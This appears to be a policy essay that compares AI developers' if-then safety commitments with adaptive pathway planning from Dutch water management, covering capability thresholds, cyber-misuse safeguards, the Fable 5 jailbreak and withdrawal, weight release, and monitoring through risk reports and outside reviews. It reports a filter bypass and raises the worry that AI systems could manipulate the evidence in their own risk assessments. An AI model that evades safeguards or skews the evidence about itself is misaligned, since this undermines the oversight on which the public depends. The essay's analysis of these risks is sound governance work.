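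Fast growth weakens this objection in one respect. If capability doubles every four months, allowing for a twofold error brings the alarm forward by only four months, whereas a cautious trigger on the New Zealand coast might come decades early. But if growth stalls, a company may never need the expensive safeguards it has already installed.

A better answer is to make the first response inexpensive, like the planning that follows a signal on the New Zealand coast. An AI company could begin by designing its security, looking for suppliers or making an agreement with a government agency. If the alarm proves false, the company has lost some staff time and perhaps a deposit. Because this early work shortens what remains to be done if the alarm is real, the company can set a higher trigger for the expensive measures, which makes false alarms less likely.

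Anthropic's first policy had some of what an early trigger needs. Staff could run simple tests first and move to harder ones only if a model did well. Before each training run, they would also forecast the new model's abilities, including how likely it was to need the next level of safeguards. Such a forecast could serve as a signal before the model exists, but Anthropic used it only to inform executives and the board.

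Cheap steps won't be enough for SL5, because someone eventually has to pay for the buildings. But written commitments seem to encourage early spending. Painter reports that companies with such policies hire more people for security and safety than he thinks they otherwise would. He also expects companies to face pressure to break their own limits if dangerous capabilities arrive before the security is ready.

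## Transfer stations and pathway maps

When a model reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready, a company with an ordinary if-then commitment can either wait or break its promise. Water planners try to avoid having so few choices by working out several routes in advance. They draw these on a pathway map, with a line for each action. A line ends where its action stops meeting the objective, and a transfer station marks where the plan can switch to another line.

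### Reading a map of the Waas River

Planners teach the method with the Waas, an invented river where low water stops boats for 29 days a year. The target is about seven. Ships carry most of the region's bulk goods to the port, so in a dry spell farmers and factories can't ship their products. Climate change will probably make the summers drier, but nobody knows by how much.

The planners simulated 30 futures, each a hundred years long. They generated ten sequences of weather for each of three climate scenarios (no change, moderate change and strong change), because a run of dry years can happen by chance in any climate. They then looked at when each action stopped meeting the target.

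The current policy fails after four years regardless of how the climate changes, because 29 days is already far too many. Its line on the map is very short and ends at a transfer station with four options.

| Option | How long it meets the target | What can follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized ships | Only until 2004 | Any of the other three |
| Small-scale dredging | Until much later in the century, but less long under strong climate change | Large-scale dredging, small ships, or medium ships as an addition |
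| Large-scale dredging | The whole century, in all 30 futures | No switch needed |
| Small ships | The whole century, in all 30 futures | No switch needed |

Because the lines run through time, planners can switch lines but never go back. The end of a line is a dead end only if they can't switch to another line there. Choosing medium-sized ships wastes money because they fail almost immediately, but the other options remain open.

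Small ships or large-scale dredging would each work for a century without another decision, but the map doesn't show their drawbacks. The planners therefore add a scorecard, which compares the routes on cost, benefits and side effects. Changing to small ships immediately has large upfront costs, and large-scale dredging is more than the river needs yet. Starting with either also creates a lock-in, where an earlier decision rules out later options or makes them very costly. A company that has just bought a fleet of small ships can't get its money back if the summers turn out wet.

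The planners prefer to start with small-scale dredging because it is relatively cheap, postpones the big investments, and leaves three later options open. One of these, adding medium-sized ships, shows that a weak action can still be worth having as part of a combination. The ships miss the target almost at once on their own, but together with small-scale dredging they meet it until the end of the century, even under strong climate change.

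The plan also needs preparatory actions, which keep a later option open or make it usable in time. On the Waas, these include measuring how often the water is low, protecting nature from the effects of dredging and finding somewhere to put the dredged soil. If the measurements later show that dredging will soon fall short, the authorities can require shipping companies to replace ageing vessels with smaller ones, which is much easier than replacing a whole fleet in a hurry.

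However, when planners include the cost of each switch, a route with several cheap steps can turn out considerably more expensive than it looked.

### One threshold and one response

Karnofsky's standard example would make a very small map, with one line for ordinary protections, one for strong protections, and a single transfer station at the capability threshold. If the strong protections weren't ready, the developer would wait at the station. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's first policy in much the same way, with a pause as the fallback.

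Waiting is sometimes the right action. But if it is the only alternative to proceeding, the company must decide whether to stop part of its business every time a safeguard is late, and it will be tempted to declare the safeguard good enough. A company with an intermediate option, such as serving only a few trusted customers, has less reason to make that claim.

In October 2024, Anthropic's policy gained something like this option when it began to allow different safeguards for different kinds of deployment. A model for the general public had to withstand intensive attempts to defeat its protections, while the company could rely on access controls and monitoring for internal use and sufficiently trusted users. However, the company introduced the change as a clarification of its requirements, and did not present trusted access as a fallback for when the public safeguards were late.

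The policies of the other two companies have similar gaps. OpenAI's framework didn't specify the response to Critical capabilities, and Google DeepMind's first framework let the company choose safeguards case by case. Choosing case by case allows for alternatives, but outsiders can't see what they are or whether the company is keeping them open.

Anthropic's map also ended early. Anthropic described its second and third safety levels in detail, but says it intentionally left the fourth and higher levels "largely undefined" because specifying safeguards for models several generations away was hard. It had promised to define the tests for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. In March 2025 it dropped that promise, saying that capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels, and committed instead to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever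 it upgraded its safeguards.

The reason is sensible, and planners are vague about distant options too. The imaginary town has not designed its storm barrier, but it knows enough about the barrier to keep the land free. An undefined safety level gives a company no such guidance, because nobody can check whether a decision made now will rule out a safeguard that has not been specified.

Anthropic could have filled the gap by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it rightly decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. By then, it also thought that the strong protections it had sketched might be impossible without collective action. A planner with that view would add a branch in case that action didn't happen. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite instead turned such protections into recommendations for the whole industry.

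### Anthropic's capabilities-to-mitigations map

The industry-wide part of Anthropic's new policy is a table of four capability thresholds, which Anthropic calls a "capabilities-to-mitigations map". The name suggests something close to a pathway map, which would need to show alternative actions, the order in which to use them, their costs and which choices rule out others.

The table has two columns of safeguards, one for Anthropic's own plans and one for its recommendations to the industry. The columns are not meant as options to choose between or to switch between when something fails.

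The safeguards are partly ordered by strictness. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends measures similar to those for known weapons, but strong enough to stop well-resourced teams. For automated research, the measures should also stop groups backed by the most powerful states. But the thresholds concern different abilities, so a model may not reach them in the table's order. Anthropic believes that several of its past models reached the threshold for sabotage by misaligned systems, which the table lists after the one for novel weapons. The table also doesn't specify when a safeguard would stop being good enough, so the safeguards' lines on a pathway map would have no end points.

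Costs are missing. Anthropic has reported elsewhere that its current protections were affordable, and its regular risk reports must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Neither replaces a scorecard, which would let a reader compare, for example, the drawbacks of blocking many harmless requests with those of serving fewer customers.

The table doesn't mark lock-ins either. A company can't take back a stolen copy of a model's weights, so the controls against theft help to prevent a lock-in, but Anthropic presents them only as protection against misuse.

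The capabilities-to-mitigations map is therefore a lookup table. It is still useful for part of the planners' work because many of the industry recommendations are objectives. The recommendation for known weapons, for example, limits how much a developer may add to the risk of a catastrophe. Planners need an objective like this before they can work out where any action fails. Anthropic wrote the recommendations this way because it had found lists of specific controls for future models "overly rigid", but the next step in DAPP would be to list several ways of meeting each objective.

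There is no threshold for cyberattacks. The row on automated research would cover them in part, since it requires that no user become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, but it applies only once a model can dramatically speed up research. Anthropic still had no separate cyber threshold in July 2026, even though hacking ability had already led to two of the year's biggest disputes over access to AI models.

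The company also planned to publish a "regulatory ladder", a set of government policies that become stricter as the risk increases. A ladder sets out only one sequence of policies, so governments would still need to know what to do if one of them failed.

### A map for cyberattacks

A small pathway map for hacking could start with the objective that access to a company's model should not make outsiders significantly more likely to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack. The axis would show the model's ability instead of years. No agreed scale runs from harmless to dangerous hacking ability, so the illustration below uses four rough levels:

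- **A:** The model explains known attacks.
- **B:** It makes a skilled attacker much faster.
- **C:** It finds and exploits unknown flaws in major software without help.
- **D:** It carries out whole attacks on well-defended targets without help.

The company has five candidate actions. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter requests with a separate system, restrict access to vetted users, remove dangerous material from the training data, or not release the model at all. "Doubtful" in the table means that an action works in some futures but not in others, which a planner's map shows as a dashed line.

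| Action | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Enough | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Removing training data | Enough | Doubtful | Fails | Fails |
| Request filtering | Enough | Enough | Doubtful | Fails |
| Vetted access | Enough | Enough | Enough | Doubtful |
| No release | Enough | Enough | Enough | Enough, if nobody steals the model |

These entries are judgements, some better supported than others. Refusal training fails early because jailbreaks are common. Removing hacking data from training may work a little longer, but hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming that a strong model can probably work out much of what is missing.

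The best-documented trial of filtering at level C is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Separate AI systems look for risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests about cyberattacks that an outside partner tried, even when the partner used any of 30 published jailbreak techniques. Outsiders testing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, in more than 1,000 hours. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic thinks preventing them completely is probably impossible, so "doubtful" seems fair.

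Vetted access lasts longer because the company knows who its users are and can watch a small group closely. It becomes doubtful at level D, where one customer's dishonest employee or hacked account might be enough to cause a disaster. Customers can't misuse a model that the company doesn't release, but the company's staff may still use it and thieves may still want it.

On a scorecard, filtering would do fairly well. Fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions switched to the weaker model, although biologists were affected more because the filters initially caught most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic also began storing all traffic from its strongest models for 30 days to help detect attacks, and some business customers disliked this. Vetted access excludes nearly everyone, but it lets defenders repair their software before attackers get a similar model. If the company doesn't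 release the model at all, defenders lose that head start and the company earns nothing from the model.

The company can combine most of these actions, as the planners did with dredging and medium-sized ships. Fable 5 has refusal training, monitoring and filters, so an attacker has to get past all three.

The next table shows which switches are open.

| Switch | Open? | What the company must prepare |
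|---|---|---|
| From refusal training to filtering | Yes, while the company runs the model itself | Tested filters |
| From filtering to vetted access | Yes | A way to check who its users are |
| From vetted access to filtering | Only when the filters are good enough | A standard for the filters and a trial on a weaker model |
| From any kind of access to no release | Yes, within hours | A replacement model for customers |
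| From a finished model to one without the dangerous data | Only by training again | A decision about the data before training |
| From released weights to any of these | No | Nothing would help |

The company can move from vetted access to filtering, even though this makes the model more widely available. Planners use the term "opportunity tipping point" for the point at which an action becomes feasible or attractive. Some actions need a successful pilot before they can be used on a large scale. If a map showed only how to tighten restrictions, a company would have no honest way to relax them and might avoid imposing them at all.

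### Why releasing weights is a lock-in

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all its options for switching to another action. People who download the weights can remove the model's refusals and run it without the company's filters. The company can't vet people it never deals with, and existing copies remain even if it takes the files down. Of the five actions, only removing training data still has an effect after release, and someone who had the missing material could probably train the model on it.

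Britain's AI Security Institute has similarly warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

That gap affects every other line on the map. If a company withholds a model at level C, it keeps that ability from the public only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. By the institute's estimate, that might take about half a year. The delay helps mainly if defenders use it to repair their software.

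A lock-in can be a reasonable choice. On the Waas, both options that create one would meet the target for a century. Publishing the weights of a model at level A is probably harmless, and it helps researchers and small companies. But people may later find ways to get more capability out of a published model, and the company can't respond if they do. The company should therefore leave a wider margin below the danger level for a model it publishes than for one it runs itself.

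Theft of the weights produces the same lock-in, even if no one at the company chose it. Protecting the weights is therefore the most important preparatory action on this map, because every other switch depends on the company having the only copy.

A competitor can copy some of a model's ability even when the model stays on the company's own servers, by collecting a large number of its answers and training another model on them. Developers call this distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using answers from Fable in this way to improve its Kimi K3 model. If he is right, general access to Fable had an effect that Anthropic could not reverse by restricting access later. Anthropic evidently takes the risk seriously, since one set of Fable 5's filters checks for signs of distillation.

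### Restricted access to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive use, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On the illustrative map, this is vetted access at level C.

Anthropic's managers restricted the model because of its hacking ability, which the table in the company's published policy did not cover. In the report that accompanied the model, Anthropic says that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had assessed the model in all four areas of the policy and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

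The decision seems to have been good, but the managers deserve more of the credit than the policy does. With a published branch for vetted access, partners and governments would have known what to expect, and managers in more of a hurry would have found that option harder to ignore.

Anthropic gave a better account of how it would return to broad release. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes its April announcement, in which the company said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but eventually wanted to offer models of the same class to everyone. It would first need safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to launch these first with a less risky Opus model. Having adequate safeguards would be an opportunity tipping point, and the Opus launch would be a pilot. Willison, who could not use Mythos Preview himself,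 thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off for giving trusted teams a head start.

The condition did not specify a threshold. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic admitted that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had sufficiently robust safeguards yet. It released Fable 5 on 9 June, after deciding that its new filters were good enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered all existing safeguards insufficient. Fast progress on the filters may explain the change, and the test results offer some support for this. But Anthropic had not published a pass mark, so outsiders could not tell how much of the change came from better filters and how much from a greater willingness to accept risk.

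### The June withdrawal

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's filters and used the model to identify several software flaws, and that in one case it had also written code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

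The government had published a different plan. On 2 June, President Trump told agencies to build a framework by 1 August under which companies could voluntarily submit models for review before release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy*, from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, notes that the department turned to export controls only ten days after the order. Few people could have predicted the use of export controls either, since the United States had never before applied them to an AI model, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser in Lawfare.

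When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that people would probably find jailbreaks, and it had monitoring to catch them. But neither the company nor the government had published a rule for how serious a jailbreak had to be before the model should be taken down.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the directive, saying that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It thought applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders had little chance to judge who was right.

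On 26 June, the government let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* quotes the commerce secretary's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also stopped harmless programming requests more often.

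In under three weeks, Anthropic went from filtering to no release, then to vetted access for some users, and then back to filtering. It could make all of these switches because it still controlled the weights. If it had published the weights on 9 June, the government's order would have achieved very little.

The switches were more disruptive than they had to be because some preparation was missing. Anthropic could have kept the models available to Americans if it had had a working identity check. If the two sides had already agreed on a scale for jailbreaks, they could have argued about a score instead of whether to have a standard at all. Anthropic began drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others only after the order. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn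 it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

Vetted access may be becoming a regular stop. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

### Moonshot's published weights

Moonshot closed off most of the actions on the map when it published the weights of Kimi K3. Before the release, American and British government testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

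The model was still well behind the leaders. In 41 tasks on flaws in the JavaScript engine used by Chrome, it never ran code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so in an average of 20. That probably puts it below level C on the illustrative map, so the lock-in may have done limited harm so far. But the same choice would be much more dangerous with a stronger model.

A developer that intends to publish its weights has to think about misuse before training, while it can still remove dangerous data. It can consider misuse again when the model is finished and the other pathways are still open. The map suggests asking at that point whether the model is safe enough to publish permanently.

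### False precision

A sceptic could object that a pathway map looks more exact than the knowledge behind it. The cyberattack map contains twenty judgements about levels that nobody can measure precisely. Once a company has written "enough" in a box, its staff may treat the word as permission to release a model and forget that it was a guess.

More calculation doesn't necessarily help. In a separate exercise about flooding on the Waas, researchers used a computer to combine 20 possible actions into sequences and test them in 150 simulated futures. The computer ran for about a week, and the researchers reduced the results to 11 routes. They acknowledged that another definition of a robust route might have produced different routes.

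Haasnoot and colleagues reply that the timing of a tipping point only has to be "roughly right". On the Waas, small-scale dredging lasts much longer in some climates than in others, but it is a sensible first step in all of them because it keeps later options open. Planners can even do without numbers and ask people which of two actions would cope with more change. Similarly, people can see that vetted access will probably last longer than filters, and that publishing the weights rules out both, without knowing the exact level at which filters fail.

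This answer works well for deciding what to keep open but less well for deciding when to switch, because a rough estimate is safe only if there is time to correct it. A town that misjudges the timing of sea-level rise by ten years can usually still build its dike. But Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump in ability than most earlier releases, and a jump like that could take a company from level B to level C before it had revised its map. The company would still need an early trigger, with a buffer big enough for the next model.

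A company can also make the map less misleading by showing conditions other than the model's ability. Fable 5 was no more capable on 12 June than on 9 June, but somebody had found a way around its filters. Planners sometimes draw several axes when more than one condition is changing. For cyberattacks, a second axis could show how much time and skill testers need to get past the safeguards. A report like Amazon's would move the company along that axis even if the model stayed the same.

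## Monitoring plans

The town's trigger of 30 centimetres is useless if nobody reads the gauge, or if the person who reads it can't get the council to act. A monitoring plan assigns these duties in advance. In *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, Hermans and colleagues (2017) ask who should monitor what, when and for whom. A plan with triggers must also name who has to act on the result. The harbour master might read the gauge every day and report the yearly average to the council, which would have to order the new dike once that average reached 30 centimetres.

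Hermans and colleagues tried their approach on the Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan for flood protection and fresh water. They found that technical and political signposts need different people to assess them. Specialists can determine the sea level, for instance, but not how much flooding residents should tolerate. Likewise, AI engineers can measure how often a filter fails, but they have no special authority on how many failures the public should accept.

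### The Dutch signal system

The Delta Programme assigned a Signal Group of ten experts on climate, water and the economy to watch for change, look ahead and judge when the next measure will be needed. Another group monitors whether the programme is carrying out its measures and whether they work. Some of the people involved did not see the point of the Signal Group, since the programme already used scenarios and updated its plans every six years.

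In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) explain how the programme chose what to monitor. The designers started with the plan and considered data later. They listed the plan's most expensive or path-setting decisions, its tipping points, and its essential assumptions. One assumption was that the Rhine can bring at most 18,000 cubic metres of water a second into the Netherlands, because at higher flows it would flood in Germany first. They then listed developments that could force a decision or invalidate an assumption. For example, higher German dikes could make the Rhine assumption false even if the climate did not change.

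They looked for things to measure only after that, at every stage from the cause of a change to the damage it does. For each signpost, they recorded why they had chosen it and who would track it. Reviewers would not accept the list without those reasons. The table shows some of the signposts.

| Concern | Main signpost | Supporting signpost | Who tracks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising sea | Projected rise on the Dutch coast | Measured global sea level, which gives a clearer trend | Signal Group |
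| Storm surges near Rotterdam | How often the storm barriers close | How often the alarm for closing them goes off | Regional programmes |
| Floods and low water on the rivers | Projected extreme flows | Average summer flow | Signal Group with other parts of the programme |
| Drought | Largest yearly shortfall of rain | Groundwater levels and farmers' use of sprinklers | Signal Group with other bodies |

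A signpost has to be measurable, timely and reliable. It is timely if its signal leaves enough time to prepare and carry out the next action, and reliable if false and missed alarms are rare. It also has to convince the people who would act on it and fit the way their institutions make decisions.

To test whether signals would come in time, researchers generated artificial weather records, some for the present climate and some for a climate 4°C warmer by 2100. They calculated when a statistical test would detect the change. For the shortfall of rain, half of the warming records gave a signal between about 2025 and 2035. A signal in average summer river flow would take until 2035 to 2045, while one in sea level would probably appear before 2035. Whether these dates are early enough depends on when the tipping point comes and how long the response takes.

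The test used the usual 5 percent significance level, so it would give a false alarm about one time in twenty if the climate had not changed. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest treating results below 5 percent as strong signals, those between 5 and 15 percent as moderate, and those between 15 and 25 percent as weak. A weak signal can be enough to start research or preparation, while a large investment normally needs a strong one. But if flood defences take twenty or thirty years to build, the authorities may have to act on a weak signal, especially if projections agree with it.

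The Dutch system was also incomplete in 2018. The programme had not set trigger values for its signposts, treated any detectable trend as a signal, and had not yet used the full system. The Signal Group's first screening had produced an early warning that the sea might rise faster than the scenarios assumed. The programme responded with more research but did not speed up construction. The design is therefore more useful for choosing signposts than for getting people to act on them.

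### Why counting floods is a poor way to watch for them

Although a flood plan exists to prevent floods, counting them is a slow way to detect a change in risk. If a flood has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, a town has a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. If the risk doubles, that chance falls only to 82 percent, so the council can learn almost nothing from ten dry years about whether the risk has doubled. By the time floods are common enough to count, the old dike has been failing for some time.

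Flood damage can also rise because people have built more houses behind the dike, even if the sea level has not changed. Planners therefore prefer to monitor something less noisy and closer to the source of the change. For example, they can track average river flow instead of extreme flow, and rainfall shortages instead of crop damage.

These substitutes are less persuasive, however. A minister will probably find money more readily after a flood than after a change in an average. This is one reason Haasnoot and colleagues recommend combining signposts that give early warning with signposts that relate directly to the harm.

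AI commitments face a more extreme version of the problem, because they are meant to prevent a kind of catastrophe that has not yet happened. The absence of such a catastrophe so far would be unsurprising whether the risk were tiny or a few percent a year. Companies are therefore right to monitor capabilities instead of waiting for attacks. But they should expect the same difficulty in persuading others, which Anthropic has already had in biology.

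### Four criteria for signposts

*How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, by Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), sets out four criteria. Relevance and observability apply to each signpost, while completeness and parsimony apply to the whole set.

A signpost is relevant if it tracks the uncertainty that could make the policy fail. It is observable if the data reveal its true value. Observability has two parts, accuracy (no systematic error) and precision (little random variation). Raso and colleagues combine the two criteria in a formula:

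informativeness = relevance × observability

The terms multiply, so a signpost that scores zero on either is useless. The size of a once-in-a-century flood is highly relevant to a flood plan, but nobody can estimate it well from a few decades of data. A planner might instead take the largest flow in each of the last thirty years and track the level that only a tenth of them exceed, which is less relevant but much easier to observe. A longer period would make the figure steadier but slower to reflect a change, because it would include more years from before the change.

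Tests for biological weapons involve the same trade-off, since quick written questions are more observable and slow laboratory trials are more relevant. But once every new model passes the questions, they lose observability too. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, the same has happened with Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability, which have reached their ceiling.

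A set of signposts is complete if it covers every uncertainty that could make the policy fail, and parsimonious if it uses as few signposts as completeness allows. One signpost can cover two uncertainties if both call for the same response. For example, a town that would raise its levees whether the river rose because of heavier rain or more paved land can monitor only the river's level. If the two causes needed different responses, the town would have to monitor them separately.

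Too many signposts can mislead as well as cost money. Two tests that measure nearly the same thing will usually agree, and their agreement is easily mistaken for confirmation. Redundancy was a good reason for Anthropic to drop the routine check of its training data, which found nothing that its other reviews had missed. Still, Raso and colleagues would keep a few signposts beyond the minimum, because an extra one may reveal something nobody had thought of.

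The criteria for signposts were developed for rivers. Unlike a river, an AI model may change its behaviour when it is measured. Anthropic warns in its policy that, once AI can automate research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A signpost could then become less observable as the danger grew.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's first policy required tests at least every three months, a limit the company once missed by three days. Anthropic disclosed the delay and extended the interval to six months in October 2024, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work. Instead of scheduling tests, the current policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as they stood no more than 30 days earlier.

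Anthropic must produce an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. The second is when it finds that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It then has 30 days to publish the analysis. The second rule matters because companies use their strongest models internally before they sell them.

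Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues check it for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

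Anthropic publishes each report with some passages removed and must disclose the removals. At least 200 employees see the full text. In each report, the company must also discuss any lapses in its safeguards since the previous report and whether it believes it has crossed a threshold.

According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months in one part of its work, covering 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic also revised its February verdict on the risk, which it had reached without knowing about the gap. No capability test could have found the fault, because it was in the safeguard, but a daily check that the filters were running might have found it within a day.

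Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes automated monitoring of how staff and AI agents use its models internally, and includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A model that reviews evidence about its own safety may find mistakes, but its review is hardly an independent check.

### External review

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a report only if it covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is above the threshold for automated research, and if the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

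The rules for a required review are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. Reviewers receive everything except what the company must legally withhold, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They also judge whether the omissions from the public version are justified. The requirement is weakened because Anthropic decides whether a model is above the threshold, and so largely controls whether a review is required.

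In practice, Anthropic has asked for reviews before it was required to. METR helped develop if-then commitments, so it is not a neutral outsider, but its reviews have been candid. METR found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), also of METR, reviewed the August report's section on misalignment using only the internal text. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review but removed nothing from it.

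Access improved in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

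Although publishing evidence about how AI speeds up research would let readers check the reasoning, it could also speed up research elsewhere. AP (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. This is still better than having only Anthropic's word, since METR was able to disclose that the missing evidence was important.

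### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI assesses models when it plans a major deployment and publishes the results with the model, rather than reporting every few months. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule the decision. If OpenAI judges that a deployment needs deeper testing, it brings in outside evaluators when suitable ones are available.

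Google DeepMind's early warning tests provide a form of regular monitoring. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, the company asks internal councils to approve its response to an alert. It also aims to tell governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but Google decides whether those conditions are met.

Tests tied to releases can miss a model that a company uses internally for months before selling it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) filled part of this gap. In a pilot, METR assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. This lets readers compare the companies, which they can't do with separate reports published on different schedules. But the companies took part voluntarily and don't have to do so again.

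### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much the choice of signpost matters. The company watches the pace of AI progress, and one way to meet the threshold is for automation to double that pace, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. If a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a year at double the pace would multiply it by 81.

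The pace of progress is highly relevant but slow to observe, because a few new models are weak evidence of a trend. In a stock-market filing of 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of the filing.

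The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. The decision depends on small choices about method when the measured value is this close to the threshold.

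On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. This was the right kind of decision for a lagging signpost, because a forecast can give an earlier signal than a measurement. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see how the forecaster made it, and Anthropic has not said which models it expects, when it expects them, or how much they will speed up research.

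An earlier signpost might be how much AI speeds up researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the speed-up needed to double the pace of overall progress. Part of that progress comes from more computing power, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra puts the speed-up needed today at perhaps ten times, because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

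A tenfold change should be easier to detect than a twofold one, and it comes earlier in the chain of causes. By Raso and colleagues' criteria, however, it is less relevant, because its link to overall progress depends on Cotra's assumptions, and less accurate, because people judge their own productivity poorly. It would be a useful early signal alongside the measured pace, but a poor replacement for it.

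The November declaration also exposes a loophole in the rule on external review, which is required when a report covers a model above the threshold. Anthropic now says that it has met the threshold but that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably has not, so it could argue that the requirement does not yet apply. METR's current access makes this loophole less urgent, but it would matter if the cooperation ended.

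### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns parts of a monitoring plan into legal duties. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds and how they apply safeguards in response. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law leaves the choice of thresholds and safeguards to developers, but they face fines of up to $1 million per violation if they break their own published frameworks. A planned response is therefore enforceable only to the extent that the framework commits the developer to it.

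New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026), a payments news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* that developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can reveal that a company has ignored its own threshold, but none of these duties requires a specific safeguard at a specific capability level.

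In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define levels of risk, describe the safeguards each level would need, and estimate when their models will reach the next level. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must respond, for example by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

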